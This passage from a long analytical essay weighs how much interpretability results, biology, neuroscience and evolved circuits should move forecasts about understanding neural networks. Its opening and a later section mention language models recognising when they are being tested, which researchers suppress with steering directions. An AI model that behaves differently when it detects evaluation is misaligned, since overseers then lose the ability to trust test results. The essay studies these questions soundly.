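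The strongest pessimists would expect even the useful tools to be fragile. They would predict, for example, that the directions researchers use to suppress test recognition will become unreliable as models change or face unfamiliar situations. Nanda's team would also expect some failures, but would expect researchers to find replacements quickly enough for the tools to remain worth using.

Learning mechanics makes a prediction that doesn't depend on any of this. By 2031, researchers should be able to measure a new collection of text and publish a correct prediction of its scaling-law exponent before anyone trains a large model on it. If they still can't do this beyond small experiments, a forecaster should lower the probability of (d) but has little reason to change the probability that auditors can find a planted fault.

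## How far an interpretability result should move a forecast

Researchers have been publishing interpretability results for years, so forecasters don't have to wait until 2031 for evidence, but it is hard to tell how much those results show. In 2022, two readers of *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, a blog post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, disagreed about this. Hubinger considered whether advanced AIs would work by explicit search, roughly by comparing possible actions and picking the best, or by something more complicated. He thought "something more complicated" was much more likely to be right but almost useless, because no specific predictions follow from it.

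The original version of the post said that the truth is always messier than people think. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was exactly wrong. Wentworth had gone into biology twelve years earlier expecting living systems to be fundamentally messy, and had found them far less so. Wentworth said the same had happened with neural networks. Many people had expected that the structure Chris Olah's team found would not exist, yet "whenever we actually delve into these systems", there turns out to be a lot of fairly simple structure. Wentworth granted that it is often not the structure people guessed beforehand, and Hubinger changed the wording to "weirder".

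A second commenter disagreed with Wentworth. If Wentworth meant that most of what a network does with its parameters is simple to humans, that did not match the commenter's experience of interpretability research, although there might be a short explanation that nobody had found. The commenter thought the work of Olah's team should make people doubt both that networks are completely uninterpretable and that they are extremely easy to interpret, but should not otherwise change their views much. On this view, people's opinions about whether humans can understand networks come largely from their priors or from evidence in other fields.

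### What the early vision research found

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responded most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and less strongly as the curve turned away from it. Colour and brightness made little difference. Together, the neurons covered the full circle of angles, with a few gaps.

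To check this, one researcher sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The strongest responses came from pictures with clear curves. But strong responses were rare, so the researchers also calculated how much each type of picture contributed to the neuron's total activity. Clear and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The researchers considered this measure conservative, because the strongest responses may matter more to the rest of the network than it suggests. They thought the remaining activity came from labelling errors, such as faint curves missed during sorting, and from noisy pictures that made the neuron misfire.

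The team also worked out how the network builds these detectors. Each one responds to short pieces of curve or line, detected by earlier neurons, that lie along a larger curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built a replacement, setting all of its weights by hand instead of training it. Its neurons responded to artificial curves of many sizes and angles in roughly the same way as the originals.

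This is unusually strong evidence that the explanation was broadly right, but the researchers left some things unexplained. Olah and colleagues said they did not understand many of the smaller weights leading into the curve detectors. Another neuron in the same network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve detectors in a week, but spent months on them.

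Later work revised the explanation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors, filling some of the gaps between the original ten. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argued that both the neurons and the autoencoder features were fragments of a single structure. They looked for groups of directions instead of single ones, and found one group that was active for curves at every angle. A curve's angle corresponds to a position on a closed loop within that group.

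The revision gives some support to both Wentworth and Hubinger. The structure turned out to be simpler than a list of separate detectors, as Wentworth would expect. The 2020 explanation predicted the neurons' behaviour well even though it apparently divided the network into the wrong units, which makes it a good example of the kind of model Hubinger describes, one that is probably wrong but useful.

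### Why both sides can feel vindicated

To decide how much these findings should move a forecast, forecasters can weigh them against four hypotheses about how much of networks' behavior people could explain with readable circuits: none of it, a small part, a large part, or all of it easily. After months of work, researchers found some circuits they could read and even rebuild, but also neurons and weights they could not explain.

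Suppose this evidence had a probability of 0.05 if no part of the network is explainable, since the researchers would have had to fool themselves repeatedly. Suppose it also had a probability of 0.05 if everything is easy to explain, since the work should then have gone faster and left less unexplained. Its probability might be 0.5 under each of the two middle hypotheses, because a team that looks in promising places can find a few good circuits whether such circuits account for a small or a large part of the network.

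Suppose a sceptic starts with probabilities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05 for the four hypotheses, and an optimist starts with 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30. Each multiplies every prior by the matching likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The sceptic's products are 0.015, 0.25, 0.075 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.3425, as do the optimist's.

| How much people could explain | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Optimist before | Optimist after |
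|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| A small part | 50% | 73% | 15% | 22% |
| A large part | 15% | 22% | 50% | 73% |
| All, easily | 5% | 1% | 30% | 4% |

Both forecasters now give the extremes less probability, as the second commenter said they should. But the sceptic still considers a small part 10/3 times as likely as a large part, and the optimist still has the opposite odds. Each forecaster's probability for the hypothesis they already favoured rises from 50% to 73%, so both may think the evidence supported them. The sceptic's probability that people could explain at least a large part rises only from 20% to 23%, while the optimist's falls from 80% to 77%.

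An optimist could object to giving the two middle hypotheses the same likelihood. Olah and colleagues reported more than a few good examples, and they believed that the *typical* neuron, or in some cases a combination of neurons, was understandable. That would be more probable if people could explain a large part of the network than if they could explain only a small part. If the likelihoods were 0.4 for a small part and 0.6 for a large part, the sceptic's probability of at least a large part would rise from 20% to 30%, and the optimist's would rise from 80% to 83%. This is a real change, but their forecasts would still be far apart.

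Testing the curve detectors more thoroughly would do little to narrow the forecasters' disagreement. The hand-built replacement makes it very hard to doubt that the original circuit detects curves, but someone who expects only a small part of a network to be readable can fully accept this without giving up that expectation.

How far a result should move a forecast also depends on what evidence came before it. The curve detectors were important news for people who had thought networks were inscrutable. Few researchers still think that no part of a network is readable, so they learn much less from another readable circuit of the same kind. A forecaster who has already accounted for the early results should not raise the probability of (a), one person explaining all of a network's performance, every time a similar diagram appears.

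### Successes that researchers chose

Wentworth's word "whenever" suggests a stronger argument. If researchers found simple structure every time they looked, and they looked in places chosen at random, even a few results would be strong evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose where to look.

Suppose that either 10% or 50% of a network's behaviours have clean circuits, meaning circuits that people can identify and understand. A researcher picks one behaviour at random and finds a clean circuit. This result is five times more likely if the figure is 50% than if it is 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 5, and someone who began with even odds should put the probability of the 50% hypothesis at 83%.

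Now suppose the researcher tries 20 behaviours and publishes a paper about one that worked. Readers learn only that at least one attempt succeeded. If half of behaviours have clean circuits, at least one success is almost certain. If only 10% do, the probability is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, so the reader should move only from 50% to 53%. The published circuit could be the same in both cases.

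If the researcher had reported all 20 attempts, readers could multiply the odds by 5 for each success and divide them by 1.8 for each failure. Six or more successes would favour the 50% hypothesis, and fewer would favour the 10% one. The full results could therefore be strong evidence for either hypothesis, depending on what happened in the 19 attempts other than the published success.

Interpretability researchers often choose easy cases for good reasons, and many say so openly. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because they are only a small step beyond edge detectors, which almost everyone agreed existed. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to it. These reasons make sense if the aim is to show sceptics that at least one such feature exists, but they also lead us to expect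 more success with curves than with a randomly chosen neuron, so the result is weaker evidence about the rest of the network. The same applies to the quotation-mark circuit, since Leo Gao's team chose its tasks for their apparent simplicity.

Some selection is much harder to detect. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that tell people what change to an input would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income for someone refused a loan. A decision often has many such explanations, and the provider can show whichever looks best. An outsider may be unable to tell cherry-picking from ordinary variation, even with a lot of information about how the provider generated the explanations. Repeating the stated procedure doesn't settle this, because the provider may have left out other explanations it considered.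 Circuits are a different kind of explanation, but researchers who publish them can leave out failed attempts just as easily.

Surveys of published work can't fully correct for this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them. This can reveal overstatement, but the sample can't include attempts that nobody wrote up. Wentworth's evidence from biology raises a similar question, since textbooks mostly describe the mechanisms biologists have worked out.

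Selection can also happen within a study of a single behaviour. Suppose a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a researcher tries 20 wrong explanations, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The researcher may then honestly believe that it explains the circuit.

### Searches that find nothing

Treating every failure as strong evidence against understanding would overcorrect for all this. A researcher may fail because the network has no short explanation, or because the researcher missed one that exists. The second commenter allowed for this. The curve detectors are an example of a missed explanation, since people who had spent months on ten neurons, with access to every weight, did not publish the single-loop description until six years later.

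A failed search is stronger evidence that nothing is there if the method usually succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose a method finds a clean circuit 30% of the time when one exists, and never reports one that isn't there. Someone who thought a clean circuit was 50% likely to exist should lower that to about 41% after the method fails. If the method instead finds existing circuits 95% of the time, the same failure should lower the probability to about 5%.

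Researchers can estimate this success rate by hiding known structures in artificial data and checking whether a method finds them. Fel and colleagues did this with data points that each combined several structures, such as circles and spheres, by adding them together. Their methods, which look for groups of directions, recovered 93–97% of the variation in each structure on average. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, because it split each structure into pieces. So if a sparse autoencoder finds only a confusing collection of features in a real network, the network may still contain a simpler structure that the autoencoder is badly suited to finding. But the test data matched the researchers' assumptions about networks, so their methods might not do as well on real ones.

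*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives an example of how to report a failure. It tests whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. The experimenters added a statement to the prompt in which an authority endorsed a particular wrong option, so they knew of one strong influence on the model's choice. They then used three methods to look for evidence that the explanation depended on this statement. None produced evidence that was specific to the statement and survived the controls. Under a rule they had set for interpreting the results, this showed only that these methods had not established a connection, not that the explanation was independent of the statement.

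A failed search is much stronger evidence if the search was well defined and there was good reason to expect success. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that once researchers formally define an explanation, finding one becomes a precise search problem, and that there is a plausible argument that the search is feasible. If the search proved infeasible, that would be an important obstacle to interpretability in general, because the post describes finding such explanations as a relatively modest goal. However, these explanations are for computers to use, and people might not understand them.

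Failures to understand small networks can also provide stronger evidence, because researchers can examine every parameter and try many more of the possible explanations. A failure would be especially strong evidence against the optimists' view if they had named the network beforehand as one they expected to understand, several teams had tried different methods on it, and those methods had reliably found explanations that other researchers had planted in similar networks. One team giving up on a commercial language model after a year is much weaker evidence, because most optimists would have expected that.

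### What makes a result informative

Three features make an interpretability result more useful to a forecaster:

- The researchers chose the behaviour before they knew whether they could explain it.
- They report how much of the behaviour their explanation accounts for.
- They use the explanation to predict what will happen on new inputs, or after new changes to the network.

Choosing behaviours in advance prevents researchers from trying 20 and publishing only the one that worked. Ideally, they would draw behaviours at random from a long list and publish the whole list along with the results. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that choosing a layer within a network because an intervention there had a large effect also biases the test that follows. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer using one set of examples and testing on another.

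The share explained matters because a partial explanation can look complete in a diagram. Cammarata and colleagues' figure of 55% shows that the other 45% of the neuron's activity came from pictures they had not labelled as curves. Without that figure, readers might have assumed that curves explained everything. Reporting how often an explanation fails is just as important. The comparison of sparse and ordinary networks in the first section gave the percentage of weights whose descriptions held up on new text.

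Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested a demanding version of this standard. Researchers would write explanations that people can understand for a small part of a realistic language model, then measure how well the model performs when it has to rely on them. They would express the result as the share of training that would produce a model of that quality. Greenblatt would be very interested in a result above 75%, even if it took a huge amount of labour, but he would bet that small improvements to sparse autoencoders won't be enough to achieve it. Such a result would help a forecaster choose between "a small part" and "a large part" much more than another well-drawn circuit would.

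Predictions on new data help expose lucky explanations. In the earlier example, an explanation that passed its first test by luck has only a 5% chance of passing an independent second one. Olah and colleagues proposed a good test of this kind: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Barez and colleagues report that researchers increasingly ask for such standards, including claims that other teams can reproduce and that evidence could disprove.

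Some predictions are so easy to get right that they cannot distinguish a good explanation from a poor one. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers can show that removing an attention head damages a behaviour, that restoring it repairs the damage, and that its activity contains relevant information they can read, and still not have established what that activity means to the network. The paper argues that they need interventions designed to test that particular claim. Similarly, a spam filter's engineers might find that removing a component lets fraud through, but not know whether the component detects fraud or supports half of the filter's other detectors.

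Hubinger's post emphasises that a false explanation can also yield correct predictions. A commenter replied that this is often true when the possible outcomes are tightly constrained, as when training forces an agent to accomplish its objective however it works inside. On less constrained questions, plausible explanations can lead to very different predictions. Hubinger agreed, and pointed to the post's advice to build several independent explanations and trust a prediction more if they all agree on it. But if they all agree, a correct prediction doesn't show which of them is right. A forecaster who wants to know whether a particular explanation is true should give more weight to a correct prediction if most rival explanations would have got it wrong.

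The sceptic and the optimist could settle much of their disagreement with a fairly small study that met these standards. Suppose they agree that "a small part" means 10% of behaviours have clean circuits and "a large part" means 50%, and that researchers try to explain 20 behaviours drawn at random. If eight attempts succeed, the likelihood ratio is about 340 in favour of a large part, and the sceptic's odds move from 10 to 3 for a small part to about 100 to 1 for a large part. If only two succeed, the optimist's odds become about 470 to 1 for a small part. The odds would be less extreme if the methods often missed circuits, or if success on one behaviour made success on the others more likely.

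The study would be harder to carry out than to analyse. Nobody has a complete list of a network's behaviours to sample from, but researchers could pick 20 words at random from ordinary text and try to explain why a model predicted each one. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a clean circuit, and they would need a lot of time, because studying ten curve-detecting neurons took months.

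## What biology, neuroscience and evolved circuits suggest

Until someone does a study like that, forecasters will rely partly on comparisons with other complicated systems that nobody designed for people to understand, usually living cells, brains and electronic circuits produced by artificial evolution. Such a comparison should move a forecast more if the system closely resembles a neural network, and less if people remember the system because it was unusually clear or unusually strange.

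### Gene networks in bacteria

John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Book Review*, about Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, gives one major reason he no longer expects living things and neural networks to be too messy for humans to understand. The essay opens with a biologist who used a computer to evolve an electronic circuit, then asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused, because nobody had designed the circuit for humans to understand. The biologist thought living things posed the same problem. Wentworth used to agree, and said the same about neural networks.

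Alon's main example is the bacterium *E. coli*. It has about 4,500 genes that encode proteins, and about 300 of those proteins are transcription factors, which turn genes on or off. One factor might become active when the cell is starving, and another when its DNA is damaged. Alon analyses a map of part of this system with 424 nodes and 519 connections, each showing that one gene's protein controls another gene.

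If mutations had produced these 519 connections at random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to the gene it started from. We would therefore expect 519/424, or about 1.2, genes that control themselves, but the real network has 40. Biologists use the term "network motif" for a wiring pattern that is much more common than expected by chance.

Another motif is the feed-forward loop, in which X controls Y, and X and Y both control Z. A random network of this size would have about 1.7 of these loops, but the real one has 42. Each of the three connections can activate or repress its target, so the loop has eight versions, but two of them make up 80% of the real examples.

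In one of these, all three connections activate their targets, and Z often needs both X and Y. When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y, whose level rises as

*Y* = *M*(1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)),

where *M* is the highest level Y can reach, *t* is the time since the signal began and *h* is Y's half-life. Z turns on only when Y reaches some threshold *K*, which takes a time of

*T* = *h* log₂(*M*/(*M* − *K*)).

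If the threshold is half of the maximum, the delay is one half-life, and if it is three-quarters, the delay is two half-lives. A signal that ends sooner never turns Z on, so the cell doesn't waste energy making proteins to digest a sugar that is about to run out. Once Z is on, it turns off as soon as the signal ends, because it needs X as well as Y. In the other common version of the loop, Y represses Z. Z turns on when X does, then turns off once enough Y has built up, which produces a short pulse.

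Someone who learns how this loop works can recognise it in 42 places. However, each loop has three connections, so the 42 loops contain at most 126 of the network's 519 connections. Adding the 40 genes that control themselves brings this to at most 166, about a third. Much of the rest is simple branching, in which one factor controls many genes. That is easy to follow, but a biologist still has to learn what each gene does.

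Alon also gives a reason to expect simple designs. The numbers of molecules in a cell vary randomly, and few designs work reliably despite this. For instance, a cell with 20% more receptors than usual on its surface might respond as if the signal outside were 20% stronger. Some receptors avoid this by turning a molecule inside the cell both on and off, which looks wasteful. If *R* is the number of receptors and *A* is the share of molecules that are on, the two processes balance when

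*Ra*(1 − *A*) = *RbA*,

where *a* and *b* are the rates at which each receptor turns molecules on and off. *R* cancels out, so *A* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) however many receptors the cell has.

This reason applies less well to neural networks, because computers can repeat their arithmetic almost exactly. Some developers make networks more robust by turning off random neurons during training. But this may cause a network to spread each concept over several neurons, so that it still works when any one is lost, which would make it harder to understand.

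### What a textbook leaves out

One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that a textbook mostly contains mechanisms that biologists already understand. The reader also thought some mechanisms might be far more opaque than others, so the book might be a poor guide to, say, how the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann could invent a new field.

This selection effect greatly weakens the evidence from Alon's worked examples, but it matters less for the motif counts, which include every connection on the map. Another commenter pointed out that the map contains only the connections biologists have found, and that loops and complicated connections are harder to detect. This may help explain why the map shows almost no feedback loops between different genes, but it doesn't explain well why feed-forward loops are about 25 times as common as expected by chance.

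Wentworth replied that a gap in biologists' knowledge doesn't show that a mechanism is opaque, although some systems probably are, such as pseudorandom number generators. Wentworth had also declared many systems in several fields hopelessly opaque, and later turned out to be wrong about most of them. These mistakes are a reason for Wentworth to be more cautious about such claims, but the systems one person studies are not a random sample.

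A different commenter distinguished the claim that the parts of living things are useful from the claim that people can understand them. Natural selection would tend to preserve useful parts even in a complete mess, so discovering that a wasteful-looking reaction has a purpose supports only the first claim. Wentworth replied that the essay was about understanding, and that repeated designs support the second claim because people can recognise them. The receptor is a good example, since the equation shows how it works as well as what it is for. But parts that make sense separately can still depend on one another in complicated ways. Another reader noted that programmers complain about this in "spaghetti code", which isn't random either.

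A forecaster who chose a more complicated organism might be less hopeful. In *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?*, Frank describes how transcription factors in organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals, interact with the folding of DNA and several other kinds of control in large, broadly connected networks. Frank thinks an engineer would design something simpler, and suggests that the extra controls may have accumulated because they did no harm or made the system more robust. Alon finds that most of the simple motifs in bacteria also appear in the networks that guide animal development, but those networks are much more tangled.

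Chris Olah has found some of the same motifs in image classifiers. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021) compares a circuit for dog heads facing different ways with a genetic "toggle switch", in which two genes repress each other. It reports that recognising another motif can make some early vision circuits up to 50 times simpler. It also warns that many standard methods for studying motifs assume a network has few connections, which is not true of most neural networks.

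Alon's *E. coli* gene network has only about 3 in 1,000 of its possible connections, while a neuron in an ordinary neural network often connects to every neuron in the next layer. In this sense the gene network is much more like the sparse networks that Leo Gao's team trained, in which about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gene networks may therefore be a better guide to whether people can build readable networks than to whether they can read the ones companies already use.

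### Brains and a microprocessor

Pessimists can point to neuroscience, where decades of work have only begun to explain the human brain. This could be because brains have no short explanation, or because neuroscientists' methods are bad at finding one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested those methods on a system people already understand.

They chose the processor used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. Engineering students learn how such a chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then adds or moves numbers. Jonas and Kording used an exact simulation of the chip as it started up three video games, and treated each game as a behaviour. They then tried several standard methods:

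- They disabled one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. A researcher might conclude that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors", but they actually do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that any program might need.
- They looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They found several with a strong relationship, although none of these directly controlled brightness.
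- They averaged the activity in each region of the chip and found rhythms much like those in brains. The rhythms were side effects of the computation and revealed little about how it worked.
- They tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. This identified some real influences but missed others, such as the effect of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on other parts of the chip's memory.
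- They searched for a few patterns that summarised the activity of all the transistors. Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these revealed little about how it processes information.

These neuroscience methods did not come close to the explanation of the chip that students learn. Because they failed on a system that has a short explanation, slow progress in neuroscience is weaker evidence that brains lack one. But the experiment doesn't show that brains have one, since a small team of engineers designed the chip in separate parts with clear functions.

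Interpretability uses similar methods, so the experiment also gives forecasters a reason to be careful about its apparent successes. A neuron that is active on tax documents may not be a tax detector, just as those transistors were not brightness detectors. However, interpretability researchers have some of the advantages that Jonas and Kording wanted. For example, they can choose inputs that isolate a single computation, much as Jonas and Kording wished to control exactly which instructions the chip ran. Jonas and Kording also thought better theories would help, because people who knew that processors contain adding circuits could have looked for them.

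A complete wiring diagram isn't enough either. In 1986 biologists published one for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but they still can't predict most of the worm's behaviour from it. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes that such a map doesn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. In 2024 researchers published a map of the about 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. A simple simulation that combined this map with estimates of which neurons excite others correctly predicted neurons that help flies start feeding when they taste sugar.

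The fly simulation is encouraging for (c), understanding that is good enough for particular uses, but it covers only a few of the fly's behaviours. The worm is a weaker precedent for failure than it first appears, because researchers know every weight in a neural network but not the strengths of the worm's neural connections. The Alignment Research Center's failure to understand a network with 432 parameters is more worrying, because it knew all the weights.

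Neuroscientists have sometimes influenced a brain long before they understood it. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that an electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and similar stimulation has since worked in every vertebrate tested. The argument in an earlier section that brains are surprisingly readable relies on this result. In its thought experiment, researchers study alien AI systems that they can't copy, pause or run again, using only ten electrodes and 1960s technology. Most people probably wouldn't expect them to find the systems' reward signals, yet neuroscientists managed something similar with rats.

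This was influence without understanding, as was Anthropic's suppression of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brain stimulation should therefore raise a forecast for (c), but it is only weak evidence that (a) one person could explain all of a network's performance or (b) people could answer any specific question about it.

### A circuit that evolved on a chip

Engineers have tried to understand a real circuit much like the one in Wentworth's story. Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to design a circuit that distinguishes a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, as described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The circuit had to use 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip, without a clock. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the lower tone takes a million nanoseconds.

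A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson's computer started with 50 random strings and scored each one by trying it on the chip. It then produced the next 50 mainly by combining high-scoring strings and making a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson set cells to constant values, much as interpretability researchers ablate neurons. Only 32 contributed. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse without them. Thompson suspected that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* reports another evolved circuit that used radio waves from nearby computers.

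Later analysis explained much of the tone circuit. The input switches between high and low, and the circuit responds to how long each high period lasts. The circuit is completely inactive during that period, but its output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the period's end. When the period ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the period's length, and two other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The researchers never found what stores the length of the period while the circuit is inactive. Their best guess was that an electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. The circuit didn't work when they simulated it or built it from separate components.

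So they couldn't fully explain even 32 cells. But they could answer the important practical question of whether the circuit might suddenly fail after working for a long time. They thought this very unlikely, because every high period resets the circuit to the same stable state.

Researchers know every number in a neural network, so none of its computation can be hidden in this way. The chip is therefore weaker evidence for pessimism than it seems, since the main thing its analysts could not explain was a physical effect. The chip is also far smaller than any language model, so the analysts' success in explaining the rest of it is weak evidence for optimism.

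The tone circuit also has the opposite selection effect from Alon's textbook, because people still discuss it for its strangeness. The researchers who analysed it thought it was probably the strangest evolved circuit anyone had reported, so an ordinary one might have been easier to understand. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a repeat of Thompson's experiment on a modern chip, using a method that can reconfigure the chip at more than 130 times the rate of earlier approaches. Researchers could use such a method to evolve many circuits and try to explain a random sample of them.

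### How the comparison sets the forecast

Neural networks are easier to study than brains, and not only because researchers have access to the weights. Image classifiers often use the same weights at every position in a picture, which reduces the number of different neurons that researchers have to understand. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* estimates that the early layers of one classifier contain about 1,000 different neurons, compared with 150 million neurons in the corresponding region of the human brain. Researchers can also study exactly the same network and build on one another's discoveries, whereas every animal has a different brain.

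On the other hand, a large language model may contain much more learned content than a bacterium. The DNA of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, which would fit in about 1.2 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than 100,000 times as much. File size is a poor guide to the length of an explanation, but even a large correction for this would leave an enormous difference. The motifs in *E. coli* are therefore better evidence that networks reuse simple parts than that people can summarise everything a language model has learned.

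Forecasters can agree on all these facts and reach very different conclusions. Suppose the question is whether, by 2050, people will be able to explain most of what a large language model does. Someone who compares the model to bacteria might say 60%, someone who compares it to evolved circuits 40%, and someone who compares it to human brains 10%. A forecaster who gives these comparisons weights of 30%, 20% and 50% would get an average of 31%. Swapping the weights for bacteria and brains would raise the average to 41% without any new evidence.

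Forecasters who treat each comparison as separate evidence can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose someone starts at 50% and halves the odds once each for the slow progress on brains, the worm and the microprocessor. The odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. But all three failures may largely be due to neuroscience's lack of good methods for turning recordings and wiring diagrams into explanations. If so, the forecaster should halve the odds only once, which gives 33%.

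Some of the evidence is also circular. Jonas and Kording suggest that because neural networks are hard to understand, brains may be too. Olah similarly argued at a 2026 neuroscience conference that if researchers can't understand language models, they probably can't understand the brain, according to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* A forecaster who then uses the difficulty of understanding brains to predict that humans won't understand neural networks is partly counting the same difficulty twice. Optimists can also double-count evidence. Alon's textbook was a major reason Wentworth changed his mind, so the book and Wentworth's opinion aren't independent evidence.

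A forecaster could avoid much of this by comparing individual properties instead of whole systems. They could ask separately how much it matters that nobody designed a network's weights, that researchers can repeat any experiment exactly, that most networks have dense connections, and that large ones store so much detail. Each property would then count only once, even if several comparisons share it.

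Direct evidence about networks should also replace some of the evidence from comparisons. Before anyone had looked inside an image classifier, *E. coli* was useful evidence that a system nobody designed could contain readable parts. The curve detectors have since shown this in networks, so *E. coli* now adds little on that point. Comparisons are still useful for questions that researchers haven't tested in networks, such as how much people will be able to explain after several more decades of work.

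## What small networks show about the length of an explanation

Small networks offer a more direct test than cells or brains, because researchers can compare an explanation with every parameter it is supposed to cover. For this they need a way to measure an explanation's length. The commenter who disagreed with Wentworth about Hubinger's post proposed judging a network's simplicity by how many bits it takes to explain a given amount of its performance to human readers, who already know a language and a great deal about the world.

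### A manual for a language model

The commenter gave the example of a model with 100 billion parameters and a loss of 2 nats per token, and asked whether a 300-kilobyte manual could explain how it reaches a loss of 2.5 nats or lower. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 14%, and 2.5 nats to about 8%, so the manual could leave out a fair amount of the model's skill.

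At six bytes per word, 300 kilobytes is about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel. The model's weights take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is more than 600,000 times as much. But this comparison is unfair to the manual, because a much smaller network could also reach 2.5 nats. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred language models, as part of the work that produced their model Chinchilla:

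*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss in nats, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. With unlimited text the last term disappears, and *L* is 2.5 when *N*^0.34 is about 502, so *N* is about 88 million. A network of that size takes up about 175 megabytes. The manual would therefore have to be almost 600 times smaller than a network with the same loss.

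These figures are only illustrative. A later re-fit of the same data puts the network at about 155 million parameters, which raises the ratio to about 1,000. If each weight holds only 2 bits of useful information instead of 16, the original ratio falls to about 70. The loss also depends on the kind of text and on how developers split it into tokens.

The manual can be shorter if it relies on what its readers already know, as in the earlier example of balloons. But if the network relies on patterns that people have no words for, the manual may need more space than the network to describe them. The commenter also set aside the possibility that a manual could be short but too hard to use.

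A manual might also help someone predict text without explaining anything about the network, for example with the instruction "guess what an educated reader would expect next." To rule this out, the commenter had in mind a stricter kind of explanation, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been developing.

### Counting surprise

ARC counts something as an explanation of a network if it yields a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's performance deduced from its structure rather than from running it on examples. One of ARC's researchers describes this as a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Testing a network on 100 inputs and reporting the average score breaks this rule.

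ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The first is a practical test of whether an estimate is at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, measures the length of an explanation. It adds up, in bits, how much in the explanation just happened to work out and how surprising the network's performance still is after the explanation.

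One example in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates rather than a neural network. The circuit feeds eight true-or-false inputs through a top half and a bottom half, then combines the results. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, although it looks random. Without an explanation, each output counts as one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

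The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits of surprise, for a total of about 107.25. Describing the pattern in the two halves' NOT gates adds 15 bits but makes the output less surprising, and the total falls only to 107.17. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. The bottom half must therefore always give the opposite of the top half, so the final OR always gives TRUE. Stating this last pattern takes 7 more bits and leaves no surprise, which brings the total to 23 bits.

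Progress can therefore look negligible until the explanation is complete. The pattern of NOT gates saved less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the final explanation depended on it. A forecaster who sees a partial explanation score badly shouldn't assume that a complete one is far away.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes 10 bits of optimisation. Nobody knows the exact number for a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

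This standard doesn't require an explanation to be short. If a network has memorised a million unrelated facts, a list of those facts may be the best explanation available, and ARC would accept it.

### From ten parameters to 432

AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that ARC released in January 2026, includes a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest one discussed in ARC's post has two neurons and ten parameters. Its list has only two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one.

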